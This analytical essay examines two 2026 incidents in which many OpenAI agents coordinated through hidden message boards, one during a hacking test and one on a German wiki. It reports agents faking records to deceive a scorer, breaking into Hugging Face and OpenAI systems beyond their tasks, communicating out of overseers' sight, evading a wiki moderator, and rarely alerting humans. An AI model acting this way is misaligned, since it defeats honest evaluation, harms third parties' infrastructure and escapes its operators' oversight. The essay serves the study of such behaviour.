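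Nobody copied or deleted agents according to how well they served the group, so selection among agents can't explain this organisation. But the agents did copy one another's habits. The first personal mailbox, on 9 July, never received a message. Another agent apparently reinvented mailboxes about five hours later, and this time the idea spread as agents saw existing mailboxes and made their own. A method for faking records spread after its inventor posted ready-made code. At least three agents seem to have found working methods earlier, but one stopped running seconds later and the other two apparently never published instructions. These habits are replicators by the working definition, because how easy they were to use affected how often agents copied them. After 13 July, more agents discovered the board and took up signing, which they had played no part in inventing.

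### Giving up a run for the others

Some projects needed information that an agent could get only by risking its own task. For example, the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped working, so some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had finished. A mistake could make them fail their own task, and they would never see the result. One wrote that this would help the other agents but not itself.

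The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, mainly among agents with little budget left. One volunteer promised to run an experiment that, if it went wrong, would almost certainly make the volunteer fail its task. It then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent urged it to "please honor commit", arguing that the volunteer was already poisoned and that the result would save hundreds of others. The volunteer wrote that its gut was against it but "continuity and fairness says go". It appears to have gone ahead, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm this.

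One agent still had a very large budget and worried about losing its chance to pass. Others pressed it to sacrifice itself, and it agreed because its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another volunteer announced a risky test and promised to report back, but was never heard from again. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

These sacrifices look less extreme given the agents' estimates of their own chances of passing. Suppose a poisoned agent thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.02 expected passes, and the others together gain 3. An agent would volunteer even if it valued another's pass at a hundredth of its own.

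An agent called 49903 shows the limits of this generosity. It had proposed the experiments on the scorer, and several other agents risked their runs to try them. It prepared an ambitious version of the experiment for its own submission but deleted it minutes before submitting. It estimated that the experiment might help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, while the risk to its own task was perhaps more than 20 per cent. The agents that agreed to near-certain failure generally thought they had little left to lose, whereas 49903 already had an answer that it thought was probably correct. These few cases can't establish a rule, but they are consistent with agents caring about others' success and caring more about their own.

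Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents trying to live off the others' work. Agents preferred projects that helped with their own task, and a small fraction worked only on those, but most shared what they found without asking for anything in return. Explicit trades were rare. The board seems to have had no policing like that in wasp and bee colonies to deter free riders. The hope of a returned favour also cannot explain why an agent would end its own run.

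### Broken holds and refusals

The agents' rules often failed when someone was in a hurry. One agent proposed a high-stakes action, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite a hold, and decided to restore its own version immediately and post a veto. A third noticed many agents breaking a hold but chose to obey it.

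Some agents had a different kind of objection. One decided that the activity against Hugging Face was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent, itself deeply involved in the attack, vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the third agent complied.

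Such restraint was rare. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined anyway, sometimes because others were already doing it. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some agents treated the board as the proper authority. One that saw an exposed private key asked the other agents to contain the exposure urgently.

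The vetoes were a form of suppression, but they mostly served the group's projects. Most of the active agents wanted to deceive the scorer, so a stronger version of Scott and West's parliament could have made the group harder for OpenAI to stop.

### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues had unusually complete records. They traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their dataset, and estimated that the dataset covered a bit over 90 per cent of activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. So they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that sometimes took the investigators a long time to catch.

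GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and warned that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They also didn't have time to check the table of motives carefully.

The investigators couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published thoughts are paraphrases. Their remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI's report is the main source on that question. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that the report contains almost no verbatim reasoning, so outsiders can't easily check its account of what the models had learned.

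### Why the agents worked together

The goals of the individual agents are enough to explain most of what happened. Nearly all of the agents wanted to get past the same scorer, and the large projects served that aim. Concern for other agents accounts for most of the rest. Some of the behaviour could also be explained by a goal that the group itself had acquired. Agents wrote about "the collective", and one concluded that it should obey the collective. Some spent their budgets on tools that might be useful to others but did nothing for their own task. If the group had a separate goal, however, assuming that goal should predict events better than assuming the goals of its members.

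One could test for a collective goal by telling the agents that the scorer does not check anything. If they submitted their flags and stopped, the projects would have been only a means to passing. If they kept building up the group's abilities, the case for a separate goal would be much stronger.

A simpler explanation is that training gave many copies of a model the same disposition. OpenAI trains its leading models to delegate work and exchange messages through an official tool. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that, according to OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, the company sometimes trains models alongside other agents and encourages them to reach objectives together. If training makes a model inclined to help other agents, every copy will have that inclination before it reads a message. This would explain why newcomers joined projects so quickly,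 with little thought about whether the work would help them.

*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* uses the same idea to explain the sacrifices. A model that had learned only to maximise its own score would cheat, but it wouldn't give up a chance to pass. A model might do both if it had learned in groups where one agent's loss could raise the group's total reward. OpenAI hasn't described the training in enough detail for outsiders to confirm this hypothesis.

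*Liquid intelligence* suggests another reason for copies to cooperate. An agent that knows another agent is its exact copy can expect it to make the same choice, so if the first cooperates, the second is less likely to take advantage. This also explains why the agents showed less loyalty to the people running the test, who are not copies. The argument applies better to sharing information than to sacrifice, because the agent that gives up its run is in a different position from the agents that benefit. Copies could still favour a policy that any agent with a ruined run should volunteer, since none knows in advance whose run will be ruined and each might benefit from the policy. But the published reasoning about sacrifice refers to peers, fairness and teams, and doesn't include this argument.

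A more specific explanation is that the agents *carried over habits from earlier training*. In May 2026, an agent couldn't get a file it needed during training, so it left a note in the software store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. OpenAI's later review found that training sometimes rewarded improvised communication. In one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to, increased sharply.

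Events in early July support this explanation. OpenAI replaced the software store on 6 July and erased its messages, so later agents couldn't have read them there. The first agents in the investigators' dataset started on the evening of 7 July, and within about 20 hours agents were communicating through the new store by a different method. The tendency to look for other agents must have survived in the model or arisen again very quickly. The first is more likely because the main model had trained while the earlier board existed.

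A general disposition and a carried-over habit are compatible explanations, and OpenAI thinks the disposition led to the habit. In its view, agents learned from the official tool that collaboration is useful, then applied this lesson where the tool wasn't available. Together, the two explain more of the evidence than a new collective goal does, with fewer assumptions. The agents' reasoning accounts for the rest, including their plan to use deception to pass a check that didn't exist.

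Agents' behaviour still depends heavily on the instructions and software they run with. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's production instructions and software could reduce agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This experiment measured break-ins, so it doesn't show whether agents would also stop helping one another. OpenAI might not want them to stop, since according to Understanding AI, it announced in September that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematics problem together in a few days.

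### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported a second case in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public websites, mostly on a German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. The agents could read the internet but weren't supposed to write to it.

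The agents' tasks were ordinary web searches. An agent typically got a series of five questions, with plenty of time for the first and sometimes little more than a minute for each of the rest. Many agents received identical questions, so one that had already found an answer could save another from searching for it. The first successful posts on the wiki, on 24 May, were mostly lists of links. On 16 June the agents began to message one another directly, and they made about 13,000 edits in the following week. The posts appear under more than 3,700 different names, though an agent could have used more than one.

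The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is strong but indirect. Many names refer to OpenAI, and 98.5 per cent of the edits on the main wiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses appeared on 21 June, and the agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a brief return in early July. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI called the activity unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and said it hadn't been able to review the findings before publication. The researchers also think the two groups were probably distinct.

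Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the wiki shows agents may organise in this way even when their task is harmless. Instructions to hack therefore can't be the whole explanation. Agents don't need an impossible task either, since a tight deadline and duplicated questions seem to have been enough. In each group, many similar agents could help one another with little effort and had a place to leave messages.

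The wiki therefore gives more reason to explain the July group's behaviour by a disposition that many agents share, and less reason to explain it by a collective goal peculiar to that group. But the two cases aren't fully independent evidence if the same kind of training led to both. The wiki tasks may even have been part of training, which could then have rewarded agents for using shared answers, though collusion.wiki treats this as uncertain. It is based only on what the agents posted, not on their reasoning, so it can't show whether any wiki agent knowingly gave up its own chances for another.

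In June, an agent noticed that a moderator was deleting wiki pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". In July, agents started their messages with "zz", and Mowshowitz thinks the wiki explains why. Wijk and colleagues had suggested a more local cause. The software store listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top, and the founder had just seen an entry that began the same way. The prefix served a different purpose in each place, so the similarity is weak evidence that a habit passed from one group to the other. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, leaves open the bigger puzzle of how so many agents came to choose the same obscure wiki.

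### Parts that united against their operator

OpenAI had built thousands of agents to take a test separately, not to solve anything together. The agents on the board organised themselves into a distributed intelligence. The answers to the three questions from the opening section therefore depend on whether the "whole" is OpenAI's test or the group that formed inside it.

Many of the agents had goals independent of the test's purpose. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, while the agents wanted to pass, even when their way of passing made the measurement useless. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The agents mostly didn't have goals independent of the group's, because its projects served what they already wanted.

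*Did they act to preserve themselves?* Agents protected their chances of passing and saved their notes in case of a crash, but some also ended their runs. They often took more care to preserve their work than themselves. When the founder ran low on budget, it passed its notes to an agent with the same task and more resources, as the harbour worker might give way to a better forecaster. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* notes that the agents earned no money and bought no computing power, so they couldn't have kept running on their own. But after Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, they turned to OpenAI's own systems and continued until OpenAI began to shut them down on 19 July.

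The group persisted at OpenAI's expense, using up the test's resources and damaging systems outside the test. OpenAI missed an early chance to intervene on 27 June, when staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier message board but advised that the test didn't need to stop. There is little sign that any agents within the group thrived by exploiting the others.

The arguments for unity among copies were about keeping a large system faithful to its builder's goal. In July most of the copies stayed united, but around a different goal. Unity was easy to maintain because OpenAI scored each agent separately and one agent's success didn't reduce another's chances. The electricity company's workers, by contrast, compete every night to stay out of the bottom fifty. If OpenAI had let only the fifty best agents pass, each agent would have had a reason to keep its discoveries to itself. The group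 also had little time to split. Many of its members, including the eleven most important coordinators of the attack, had stopped running by early on 12 July, apparently because of something outside their control.
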